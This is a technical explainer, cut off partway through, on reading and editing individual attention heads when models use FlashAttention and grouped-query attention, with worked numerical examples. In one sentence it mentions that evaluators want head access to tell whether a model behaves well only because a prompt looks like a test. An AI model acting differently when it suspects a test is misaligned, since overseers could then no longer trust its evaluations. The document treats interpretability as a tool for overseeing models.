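# Reading and editing individual attention heads under FlashAttention, grouped-query attention and multi-head latent attention

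## What an attention head computes and what researchers want to read

An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called its residual stream, to which every layer adds its result. Only attention layers move data from one token to another, as Taylor (2024) points out in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*. Researchers therefore have to look at the heads to learn how the end of a prompt came to depend on its beginning.

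Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, learned to read and edit attention heads on small models that stored everything a head computed. This is harder in current models. Their fast attention code computes the softmax in pieces and never stores the resulting attention weights, and newer architectures make several heads share keys and values, or rebuild every head's keys and values from one short vector per token.

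### From queries to head output

Take a prompt of n tokens and let $x_i$ be the residual-stream vector of token i. Each head has three learned matrices, which turn that vector into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

Queries and keys settle how much one token draws on another, and the values are what it draws. For token i and every token j up to and including i (these models cannot look ahead), the head takes the dot product of query and key and divides it by the square root of the head size d, the length of those vectors:

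$$S_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

These are the attention scores. Many recent models also rotate the queries and keys beforehand by an angle that depends on the token's position. The softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the values in those proportions:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{S_{im}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

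The table A is the attention pattern and z is the head output.

A small invented case makes this concrete. The prompt is "Ann saw Ann" and the head size is 4. Suppose the last token has the query (3, 0, 1, 0) and the three tokens have the keys (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0). The dot products are 6, 0 and 2, and dividing by √4 gives scores of 3, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 20.09, 1 and 2.72, which sum to 23.80, so the weights come out at 0.844, 0.042 and 0.114. If the values are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), the head output for the last token is (0.844, 0.042, 0.114, 0). With made-up scores for the middle token as well, the whole pattern is:

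| Token doing the attending | to "Ann" | to "saw" | to second "Ann" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "saw" | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0 |
| second "Ann" | 0.844 | 0.042 | 0.114 |

The softmax makes the weights in each row sum to one, so raising one weight lowers the others. If the key of "saw" changed so that its score in the last row rose from 0 to 3, the weight on the first "Ann" would fall from 0.844 to 0.468, even though its own score had not changed. A researcher who edits a score before the softmax still gets a row that sums to one, but one who overwrites a weight afterward has to rescale the rest of the row by hand.

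One step remains. The layer puts the outputs of its H heads side by side and multiplies them by a matrix $W_O$, the output projection. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, cut this matrix into one block per head and observed that the product is then a plain sum:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} z^1 \\ \vdots \\ z^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\, z^h$$

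Each head adds its own vector to the residual stream, and a researcher can study or remove that vector separately. Elhage and colleagues multiplied each head's weight matrices in pairs. The product of the query and key matrices controls which positions the head attends to, and the product of the output and value matrices controls what information it moves from them.

The sizes matter for everything to do with storage. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads, one layer holds:

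| Quantity | General shape | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | n × model width | n × 768 |
| Queries, keys, values (each) | heads × n × head size | 12 × n × 64 |
| Scores, pattern (each) | heads × n × n | 12 × n × n |
| Head outputs z | heads × n × head size | 12 × n × 64 |
| Output projection, one block per head | heads × model width × head size | 12 × 768 × 64 |

At the model's full context of 1,024 tokens, one head's output contains 65,536 numbers and its pattern contains 1,048,576. All 144 heads together produce about 151 million pattern entries for a single prompt, and a prompt twice as long would produce four times as many.

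### Reading patterns, and the dispute over what they explain

Researchers usually access these quantities with a hook, a function attached to a point in the model. When a tensor (an array of numbers) passes that point, the function can copy or replace it. PyTorch, the software library in which most open models are written, offers hooks only at the boundaries of modules, its named building blocks, as Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. Hooks can't access a quantity that is created and discarded inside a module unless someone rewrites the module.

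An attention pattern can suggest what a head does. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads attended from the second "John" back to the first. These heads also attended strongly to an earlier copy of the current token in strings of random tokens, as one would expect of duplicate-token heads. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists them by layer and head, counting from zero, as (0,1), (0,10) and (3,0). Researchers need these indices to find the same heads again and intervene on them.

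Other heads put most of their attention on the first token. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B goes there. They also examined one head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token, which has the smallest value vector. A large weight on such a small value adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so the head is then effectively off. Someone who saw only the attention pattern would mistake that large weight for the strongest connection in the prompt.

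Attention patterns in larger models can mislead in further ways. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) browsed the patterns of heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 over many ordinary texts. They found that a head already known to measure line width also does two unrelated things. It links the two halves of a split year, such as 1 and 776, and the pieces of long words. They had to vary the year in a fixed prompt to discover that the head attends strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. Another head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to a stray "a", because an earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. The tokens alone would not have revealed this cause, and finding it took both patterns from many texts and the ability to test new ones.

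Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour at all. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that predate the transformer, with one attention step on top. One of their models classified a film review as negative while attending to the word "waste". They constructed other weights that emphasised "was", and the prediction stayed the same. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, and that the weights alone give no reason to prefer one over the other.

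Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what one means by explanation, and that weights may offer *an* explanation without being the only one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights directly, separately for each example, instead of through the network that computes them. On some of the datasets, attention was hardly needed. Using uniform weights lowered the F1 score on one news-classification task only from 0.964 to 0.960. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to produce weights that differed from the originals, and used those weights to guide a simpler network. The simpler network did much worse with them than with the original weights on three of four datasets, and just as well on the fourth.

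Both sides tested classifiers with a single attention step, so their results are at most a warning for language models with hundreds of heads. Dangal and Shakya (2026) studied the question in small language models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They added a bias to the scores of function words and punctuation, which raised the attention on those tokens by 16–24%. Behaviour did not change in GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models, got somewhat worse in the larger one, and improved in some cases and worsened in others in OPT-1.3B. But they applied the same bias to every head in every layer, and they confirmed the shift in attention only over a distance of five tokens, while the behavioural effects were missing at distances of 40 to 90 tokens. The experiment is evidence against using average attention as a guide to behaviour,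 but it has little bearing on any particular head.

Most of the field responded to the debate by using attention patterns to form hypotheses about what a head might be doing and interventions to test them. Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe this approach in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

### Silencing, patching and tracing a head

The crudest intervention is to set a head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later layers rely on the head's average output as a constant. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over comparable sentences. Ablation can still be misleading. When they ablated all the heads that copy the right name into the answer, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead.

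Where the hook is placed also matters. Before the output projection, each head in GPT-2 has its own 64 numbers per token. The projection mixes the heads, so no group of 64 numbers after it belongs to a single head. People still hook the wrong side of the projection because the output of the whole attention module is convenient to hook. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares hooks before and after the projection on a copying task. The measured effects per head were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

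Patching is a finer intervention, in which the researcher runs the model on one prompt but substitutes, at a chosen point, a value it computed on another. Wang and colleagues patched the influence of four earlier heads on the queries of the name-copying heads, whose attention then shifted towards the wrong name. Researchers can edit keys in a similar way. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text about "Aunt Sally" that ends at a later "Aunt". In a chosen 3–10% of heads, they removed the component that represents the name of an aunt or uncle from the key side of "Sally". The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. When they also froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits, presumably because those heads could no longer compensate.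 Such an experiment needs write access to the keys of some heads and to the patterns of others.

Tracing measures what each head contributes without changing the model. Because the layer's output is a sum of the heads' terms, a researcher can take one head's term and measure how far it pushes the final prediction towards a given word. Kamath and colleagues also split the link between two features (directions in the residual stream with a recognisable meaning) among the heads that carry it. Each head's share is the product of the strengths of the two features, how well the head's value and output matrices connect them, and the attention weight between the two tokens. Calculating this share therefore requires the attention pattern, which contains those weights.

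### How a model runs on a GPU

A server runs a language model in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, and each head computes a full n × n pattern. In decode, it generates one token at a time, and each head uses the new token's query to compute one new row of the pattern. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the server stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. It does not store the queries, so they must be saved separately if researchers want to reconstruct a pattern afterwards.

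A GPU's main memory is large (tens of gigabytes) but relatively slow. It holds the weights, the KV cache and whatever one GPU program, or kernel, stores for the next. On-chip memory is far faster, but each processing unit has only hundreds of kilobytes of it. A fused kernel combines several steps and keeps the intermediate results on the chip. A hook can't copy those results because it can copy only what reaches main memory.

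Optimizing for speed creates a second difficulty. Launching GPU operations one by one from Python takes CPU time, and the GPU may have to wait for the CPU during decode, when each operation is small. Servers therefore record the sequence of operations once as a CUDA graph (CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs) and replay it for each token. Python doesn't run during a replay, so ordinary Python hooks don't fire.

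The word "eager" causes confusion here because it has two meanings. Eager attention is the plain, unfused implementation, which writes the whole attention pattern to main memory. Eager execution means launching operations from Python instead of replaying a CUDA graph. With a fused kernel under eager execution, hooks run but there is no pattern for them to read. When a CUDA graph replays eager attention, the pattern is written to memory, but the hooks don't run.

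### How to judge a tool for head access

Outside evaluators have reason to ask for access to a model's attention heads, because they cannot tell from its answers alone whether it behaves well for the reason it gives or because something in the prompt looks like a test. With access, they can see which parts of the prompt fed into an answer and check this by intervening on the heads.

A tool's usefulness to a researcher depends first on which quantities it can read and which it can edit. Many tools can read far more than they can edit. It depends next on how much the tool slows the model down, which researchers should measure against the same model in its normal fast configuration. A tenfold slowdown hardly matters for one prompt but may rule out a survey of a million.

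Faithfulness is how closely the tool's output or edit matches the computation the model performs when run normally. It has three parts. The first is numerical agreement. A pattern recomputed with different rounding will differ a little from the one the model used, and a hook can disturb the model it observes. When Yu and colleagues ran a small Qwen3 model in 16-bit precision, hooks on queries and keys slightly changed its output, while hooks on values and head outputs left it bit-for-bit identical. The second is whether the heads in the report correspond to the model's own quantities. A tool may show a separate key for each head where the model stores one key for several, so editing "one head's key" in the tool is not the same as editing the key the model stores. The third is what the tool leaves out, which may be small weights, some of the layers or one of the two phases.

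A tool could meet every requirement and still show its user the wrong unit of computation. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors, where the correct computation for each factor is known in advance. The task determined only the heads' combined contribution, so the models did not have to give each factor its own heads.

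## FlashAttention: why the attention pattern is never stored

FlashAttention computes attention in a single fused kernel and never writes the attention scores or the attention pattern to the GPU's main memory. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *FlashAttention* to make transformers faster on long texts. Each head's output is the same as under the standard formula, apart from rounding. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) note in *ORIGAMI* that kernels of this kind are now the default in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models.

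### The cost of storing a pattern

Unfused attention works in three steps. The GPU multiplies queries by keys and writes the scores to its main memory. It then reads the scores back, applies the softmax and writes the pattern. Finally, it reads the pattern back, multiplies it by the values and writes the head outputs. Between the second and third steps, the whole pattern is in main memory, where code can copy or change it.

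Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads. At two bytes per entry, its patterns for a prompt of 1,024 tokens take up

$$32 \times 32 \times 1{,}024^2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 2^{31} \text{ bytes} = 2 \text{ GiB}$$

A prompt of 16,384 tokens is 16 times as long, so its attention patterns need 256 times as much memory, or 512 GiB. That would fill almost seven 80 GB GPUs. The KV cache for the same prompt takes only 2 GiB, partly because each group of four query heads shares keys and values.

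A model that runs with unfused attention doesn't need all 512 GiB at once, because it can free one layer's pattern before it starts on the next. One layer still takes 16 GiB for the pattern and another 16 GiB for the scores. The problem arises during prefill, because in decode each head adds only one row per generated token. At a context of 16,384 tokens, the new rows of all 1,024 heads total 32 MiB.

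Dao and colleagues cared more about speed than about memory use. Their GPU, an Nvidia A100, moves data to and from main memory at 1.5–2.0 terabytes per second, and to and from on-chip memory at about 19 terabytes per second. In each layer of the Llama example, unfused attention writes and reads 16 GiB of scores, then writes and reads a 16 GiB pattern. At 2 terabytes per second, these transfers take about 34 milliseconds per layer and 1.1 seconds for the whole model, not counting arithmetic. By comparison, one layer's queries, keys, values and head outputs total about 0.3 GiB.

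Dao and colleagues measured the difference on the attention of GPT-2 medium, in batches of 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. For a forward and a backward pass, their kernel cut the traffic to main memory from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and the running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, although it performed 13% more arithmetic. FlashAttention still computes every score, so its arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt length, but the extra memory it needs grows only in proportion to the length.

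### Computing a softmax in pieces

The softmax makes attention hard to fuse because it divides each score's exponential by a sum over the whole row, so no weight is final until the head has scored every key. The exponential of a raw score can also overflow, since e^90 is already too large for a 32-bit float. Software avoids this by first subtracting the row's largest score from every score. This leaves the weights unchanged, but the software must find the largest score before it can start on the sum.

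Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, computed the maximum and the sum in one pass. Their program keeps a running maximum and a running sum of exponentials relative to that maximum. When it finds a larger score, it multiplies the old sum by exp(old maximum − new maximum), which makes the sum relative to the new maximum. They proved by induction that the result equals the ordinary one. Their method made softmax up to 1.3 times as fast on long vectors, but the program still wrote out all the weights at the end.

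An attention head can skip that last step because the rest of the model uses only the weighted sum of the values. The same correction works on a partial weighted sum, so the kernel can multiply each batch of provisional weights by the corresponding values, add the result to the output, and discard the weights. Dao and colleagues credit Rabe and Staats with an earlier method that also avoided storing the pattern. Rabe and Staats aimed to reduce memory use rather than memory traffic, and their method ran no faster than standard attention.

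The kernel handles one block of queries, often 128 of them, as follows:

1. It loads the queries from main memory onto the chip. For each query it sets a running maximum m to minus infinity, and a running sum ℓ and a partial output o to zero.
2. It loads a block of keys and the matching values.
3. It computes the scores of these queries with these keys. For blocks of 128, this is a tile of 128 × 128 numbers.
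4. For each query, it takes the largest new score and raises m to it if the new score is larger.
5. It rescales ℓ and o to the new maximum, then adds the contributions of the new keys.
6. It loads the next block of keys and overwrites the old scores.
7. After the last block, it divides o by ℓ to get the head output z, and writes z to main memory.

For one query, with m′ as the new maximum and j running over the keys in the current block, steps 4 and 5 are:

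$$m' = \max\left(m, \max_j S_j\right), \qquad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\,\ell + \sum_j e^{S_j-m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'}\,o + \sum_j e^{S_j-m'}\,v_j$$

The kernel also writes one more number per query and head, the log-sum-exp:

$$L = m + \log \ell = \log \sum_j e^{S_j}$$

The second equality holds after the last block, when the sum covers all the keys that the query can attend to.

### One row by hand

Suppose a query attends to four keys in two blocks, with scores of 1 and 2 in the first block and 3 and 0 in the second. The head size is 1, so the output is a single number, and the four values are 10, 20, 30 and 40.

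In the first block the maximum score is 2. Subtracting it from each score and exponentiating gives $e^{-1} = 0.368$ and $e^0 = 1$, which sum to ℓ = 1.368. The partial output is 0.368 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 23.68. If the row ended here, the second key would receive 1 / 1.368 = 0.731 of the attention.

The second block contains a score of 3, which becomes the new maximum. The kernel multiplies the old sum and the old output by $e^{2-3} = 0.368$, and adds the new exponentials, 1 and 0.050:

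| | m | ℓ | Partial output o | Second key's share so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After scores 1, 2 | 2 | 1.368 | 23.68 | 0.731 |
| After scores 3, 0 | 3 | 1.553 | 40.70 | 0.237 |

Dividing 40.70 by 1.553 gives a head output of 26.21. The ordinary softmax of 1, 2, 3 and 0 is 0.087, 0.237, 0.644 and 0.032, and the average of the four values with these weights is also 26.21.

The second key's weight fell from 0.731 to 0.237, although its score stayed at 2. Anyone who copied the provisional weights out of the kernel after the first block would have recorded a value about three times too high for this key. Further keys can only lower a weight, but the size of the drop is unknown until the kernel has scored the last key.

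By then the kernel has overwritten the earlier scores. It has only 26.21 left, which isn't enough to recover the weights, because countless other patterns would produce the same number. The output of a real head doesn't determine the weights either. With a head size of 128 and a prompt of 16,384 tokens, the head output for the last token gives only 128 equations for 16,384 unknown weights.

### Rebuilding weights from L

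In the worked row L is 3 + log 1.553 = 3.440. It turns any score into its final weight:

$$A_{ij} = e^{S_{ij} - L_i}$$

For the second key this gives $e^{2 - 3.440} = 0.237$, without using the other three scores. A researcher who has saved the queries, the keys and L can therefore compute a single weight in a long prompt with one dot product and one exponential. Without L, the researcher needs the scores of the whole row, because L is the part of the calculation that depends on the other keys.

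Training with FlashAttention already depends on this formula. After the forward pass, a training program works backward through the layers to compute how the loss (the measure of error) would change with each query, key and value. Computing these gradients requires the attention pattern, so standard attention keeps it from the forward pass. FlashAttention keeps only the head outputs and the softmax statistics. Its backward kernel reloads blocks of queries and keys, recomputes their scores, turns them into final weights, and discards the weights immediately after using them.

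One step in the backward pass seems to require a complete row of the pattern. The gradient of a score depends on a sum, over all keys, of each weight times the gradient with respect to that weight. Dao and colleagues showed that this sum equals a dot product of two short vectors, which are the head output and its own gradient. With φ for the loss:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial A_{ij}} = z_i \cdot \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial z_i}$$

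The kernel can therefore finish one tile at a time here too. The gradient with respect to the pattern never reaches main memory either, so methods that rank attention weights by their gradients can read neither the weights nor the gradients.

Rebuilding the weights outside the kernel requires exactly the inputs the kernel used. In models that rotate queries and keys, a hook on the layer that produces the queries copies them before the rotation, so they still have to be rotated. The scaling factor and the mask that hides later tokens must also match. If a row rebuilt with L doesn't sum to one, apart from rounding, some input differs from the kernel's.

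The match won't be bit-exact. In 16-bit precision, the kernel rounds each exponential before multiplying it by a value, which changes the exponential by at most about 0.4% in the common BF16 format. Unfused attention isn't necessarily more accurate. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) found in *FlashAttention-3* that their kernel had a smaller numerical error than standard attention in 16-bit precision, because it keeps intermediate results such as the rescaled sums in 32 bits.

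### What versions 2, 3 and 4 changed

All four versions of FlashAttention keep the scores and the pattern on the chip. They differ in the softmax statistics they return and in the arithmetic a researcher has to reproduce.

The original kernel went through the blocks in a different order from the one above. It took one block of keys at a time and ran through all the queries, so it had to write every query's partial output, m and ℓ to main memory and read them back for the next block of keys. The kernel overwrote these partial outputs before any other program could run.

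*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) swapped the two loops so that the partial output of a query block could stay on the chip until it was complete. It also replaced the two saved statistics with L alone. It runs about twice as fast as the first version. In language models, part of its speed comes from skipping tiles in which every key lies after every query, since those scores would receive zero weight.

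The pseudocode in the FlashAttention-2 paper mistakenly divides the old output by $e^{m-m'}$ instead of multiplying by it. The FlashAttention-3 paper repeats the mistake. *A Case Study in CUDA Kernel Fusion* (Bikshandi and Shah, 2023) gives the correct factor in its description of FlashAttention-2.

In version 3, Shah and colleagues rearranged the work for Nvidia's H100 so that the chip computes the softmax of one block while it multiplies matrices for another. In 16-bit precision, the kernel is 1.5 to 2 times as fast as version 2 and returns the same two outputs, z and L. The paper also introduced an 8-bit mode, in which the kernel computes scores from 8-bit copies of the queries and keys. A researcher who recomputes the scores from the 16-bit originals therefore gets somewhat different weights from those the model used.

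*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the kernel for Nvidia's newer B200. The B200 multiplies matrices about twice as fast as the H100 but computes exponentials no faster, so the softmax became a bottleneck. The new kernel approximates some of the exponentials with a polynomial, using otherwise idle hardware. The paper reports doing this for 10–25% of the entries in each row, and that after rounding to BF16 the worst-case error is practically the same as with the hardware exponential.

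Version 4 also skips most of the rescaling. It raises m only if the new maximum would shrink the old results by a factor of more than 256. In the worked row the factor is 2.7, so version 4 would leave m at 2. The sum would then be 1.368 + $e^{1}$ + $e^{-2}$ = 4.222, and L would be 2 + log 4.222 = 3.440. This is the same L as before, because L doesn't depend on the choice of m. L is therefore a better quantity to save than m and ℓ, which are meaningful only as a pair.

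Some fast kernels save a different number instead of L. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) subtract a fixed number from the scores instead of a running maximum, which removes the rescaling when no mask hides later tokens. For the backward pass, they save the reciprocal of the softmax denominator. With a shift of zero, the worked row has a denominator of 31.19, so the kernel would save 0.0321. Multiplying this by $e^2$ gives the second key's weight of 0.237. A tool written for L would compute wrong weights from such a kernel unless it converted the saved number, which requires the shift.

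Whether the released kernel returns L depends on the version and on what the caller requests. Older releases of version 3 always returned it. Newer ones return only the output unless the caller sets `return_attn_probs`, according to *Fix Flash Attention 3 interface for new FA3 return format*, a code change in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models. Version 4 writes L only if training needs gradients or the caller requests it, so by default it does not write L on a server that generates text.

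In version 3, that option adds L to the returned values, not the attention pattern its name suggests. In the older interface, it adds L and a matrix called S_dmask. Context7's *flash attention* documentation describes the matrix as an aid for testing and warns that its scaling may be wrong, although S_dmask looks more like what a researcher wants than L does.

### What a hook can still reach

PyTorch hooks run only at module boundaries, so they can't read an attention pattern that a module computes but doesn't return. If the attention is unfused, a researcher can rewrite the module in Python to return the pattern as well. This doesn't work with FlashAttention, because no Python variable holds the scores: the module passes the queries, keys and values to one GPU program and gets back only the head outputs. The researcher has to change the GPU program, replace it with unfused attention, or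 recompute the scores elsewhere.

The chip never holds a complete attention pattern for a long prompt. Each of the H100's 132 processing units has 228 KiB of shared on-chip memory and 256 KiB of registers, which hold the values used in its arithmetic. A tile of 128 × 128 32-bit scores takes 64 KiB and fits, but the scores of 128 queries with all 16,384 keys would take 8 MiB. The B200 keeps the tiles in an additional on-chip memory of 256 KiB per unit, which is also far too small. Different units work on different heads and query blocks at the same time, and each soon overwrites its tile.

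Everything that enters or leaves the kernel does pass through main memory. For Llama-3.1-8B, with all layers and heads counted and L stored in four bytes, the inventory looks like this:

| Quantity | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens | In main memory under FlashAttention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 256 MiB | 4 GiB | Yes, before the kernel runs |
| Keys and values | 128 MiB | 2 GiB | Yes, before the kernel runs |
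| Head outputs z | 256 MiB | 4 GiB | Yes, after the kernel runs |
| L | 4 MiB | 64 MiB | Only if the kernel returns it |
| Scores | 2 GiB | 512 GiB | No |
| Pattern | 2 GiB | 512 GiB | No |

Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 interpretability methods and found that eight hook locations per layer were enough for all of them. Seven of these locations hold values that a model writes to memory anyway. Only the attention weights are not stored, so Blum and colleagues built FlashInspect, a modified kernel that exports the largest ones.

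Silencing a head, patching its output and measuring its direct effect on the prediction use only z, so they work unchanged under FlashAttention. Reading what a head attends to now takes an extra calculation, which needs little compute for a few rows of the pattern. Rebuilding and keeping every pattern for a long prompt again takes the 512 GiB of memory.

Edits to the pattern are affected most. A researcher can change a query before the kernel runs, but this alters a whole row of the pattern. Changing a key alters a whole column, for every later token that attends to it. Neither method can normally change how much one token attends to another without changing other scores. Version 4's code does, however, accept a small function, score_mod, that modifies scores inside the kernel.

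For a single connection there is also a way through the head output. Suppose a researcher wants to know what token i would have received if it could not attend to token j at all, with the remaining weights scaled up to sum to one. The answer is

$$z_i' = \frac{z_i - A_{ij}\,v_j}{1 - A_{ij}}$$

In the worked row, blocking the third key gives (26.21 − 0.644 × 30) / 0.356 = 19.35, the same result as a softmax over the other three scores. The edit needs one rebuilt weight, one value and a hook on z. It becomes unreliable when the blocked weight is close to one, because the division then magnifies the rounding errors in z. Researchers often most want to test heads that attend almost entirely to one token, which is when this problem occurs.

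## Grouped-query attention: heads that share keys and values

In grouped-query attention (GQA), several query heads share one set of keys and values. Each query head still has its own attention pattern and head output z. According to *PeekKV* (2026), a paper on shrinking the KV cache, most open-weight models now use GQA, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen. A researcher can get around FlashAttention by running the same model with slower code, but that doesn't work for GQA because the sharing is part of the model.

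### Why models share keys and values

For each token it generates during decoding, the GPU reads the keys and values of all earlier tokens (the KV cache) from main memory. A server can read the model's weights once for a whole batch of requests, but it has to read each request's KV cache separately. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) proposed multi-query attention, in which all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values and differ only in their queries. In a translation model with eight heads, this cut the decoder's time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Translation quality fell slightly, from 26.7 to 26.5 BLEU.

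In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) found that multi-query attention could make training unstable and somewhat reduce quality. They proposed a compromise that divides the H query heads into G groups and gives each group one key-value head (one set of keys and values). With G = 1 this is multi-query attention, and with G = H it is ordinary multi-head attention.

"GQA: Training Generalized Multi-Query Transformer Models from Multi-Head Checkpoints" tested grouped-query attention by converting an existing model, T5-XXL. The original heads' key matrices were averaged within each group, as were their value matrices, and the model was then trained for another 5% of its original pre-training steps. The original model took 1.51 seconds per sample and scored 47.2 on average over seven tasks. The multi-query version took 0.24 seconds and scored 46.6, while the version with eight groups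 took 0.28 seconds and scored 47.1.

The saving is easy to calculate for current models. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the cache size per layer, at two bytes per number, as 2 × tokens × key-value heads × head size × 2 bytes. Both models below have a head size of 128:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 28 |
| Query heads per layer | 32 | 28 |
| Key-value heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
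| Query heads per group | 4 | 7 |
| KV cache at 16,384 tokens | 2 GiB | 0.9 GiB |
| The same with separate keys and values for every head | 8 GiB | 6.1 GiB |

Multi-head latent attention compresses the cache differently, but Raschka expects GQA to remain attractive because it is simpler to implement and train.

### What belongs to the head and what belongs to the group

Count heads from zero and let r be the number of query heads per group. Query head h then uses key-value head g = ⌊h/r⌋. In Llama-3.1-8B, query heads 0 to 3 use key-value head 0, heads 4 to 7 use key-value head 1, and so on. The formulas for a single head need only a change of index:

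$$A^h_{ij} = \frac{e^{S^h_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{S^h_{im}}}, \qquad S^h_{ij} = \frac{q^h_i \cdot k^{g}_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad z^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, v^{g}_j$$

The two matrix products that Elhage and colleagues used to describe a head also survive:

$$M^h_{QK} = (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^{g}, \qquad M^h_{OV} = W_O^h\, W_V^{g}$$

In Llama and Qwen, the position-dependent rotation sits between the query and key matrices in the first product. The four heads of a Llama group use the same 128-number key for each earlier token, but each head has its own query and can respond to different features of that key. The heads also share value vectors, but each has its own block of the output projection and can write its result to the residual stream in a different direction.

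If two heads in a group had identical patterns, their outputs z would also be identical, and they would act as a single head whose output block is the sum of their two output blocks. Under ordinary multi-head attention, two heads with identical patterns can still move different information.

Rebuilding a pattern from saved queries, keys and L works as before, provided the tool pairs each query head with the right key-value head.

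### Patching one key-value head

An edit to a key or value in Llama-3.1-8B affects four query heads. Suppose the three keys from the earlier "Ann saw Ann" example, (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0), now belong to key-value head 1. For the last token, query head 4 has the same query as before, (3, 0, 1, 0), and heads 5, 6 and 7 have the queries (0, 3, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 2).

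A researcher now replaces the key of the first "Ann" with one computed on another prompt, (0, 2, 0, 2). The last token's attention to the first "Ann" changes as follows:

| Query head | Before | Shared key patched | Key patched for head 5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.212 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 0.154 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.114 | 0.045 |
| 7 | 0.576 | 0.787 | 0.576 |

The patch lowers the weight in head 4 and raises it in the other three. If the model's answer hardly changes, the researcher cannot tell whether the key is unimportant or the heads' effects cancelled out.

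Patching a value leaves all four patterns alone. Each head's output changes in proportion to how much that head attends to the token, so the layer's output for token i changes by

$$\Big(\sum_{h \in g} A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h\Big)\,(v'_j - v_j)$$

where v′ is the new value and the sum runs over the heads of the group.

### Isolating one query head

The last column of the table requires an edit that applies only to head 5. The general method is to compute the layer's attention with the patched keys or values, keep head 5's resulting z, and insert it into an otherwise normal run. The other three heads keep their original outputs. This needs only a hook on z, so it works with FlashAttention.

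For a single token there is a shortcut. If the patch changes the score between tokens i and j by δ, the new output of head h is

$$z'_i = \frac{z_i + A_{ij}\,(e^{\delta}-1)\,v_j}{1 + A_{ij}\,(e^{\delta}-1)}$$

where every quantity is the one for head h. The formula given earlier for blocking a connection is the limit in which δ goes to minus infinity. For a patched value, the new output is simply $z_i + A_{ij}(v'_j - v_j)$. In both cases the researcher has to repeat the calculation for every later token whose attention the edit should affect, including those the model generates afterwards.

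No setting of the model's weights could produce the edited state, because with any weights, heads 4 to 7 receive the same key for each token. A different query matrix for head 5 might match the new scores on one prompt, but head 5 would still have the same key as head 4.

The edit is still a well-defined causal test. The layer uses the shared key in four separate dot products, one per query head, so a researcher can replace the key in one of them and hold the other three fixed. Each replacement produces exactly one output, and the difference between that output and the normal one is the effect that changing the key has through head 5. Wang and colleagues relied on the same reasoning when they patched the influence of earlier heads on the queries of the name-copying heads alone. All the heads in a layer normally read the same residual stream, so that experiment also created a state the model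 could not reach by itself.

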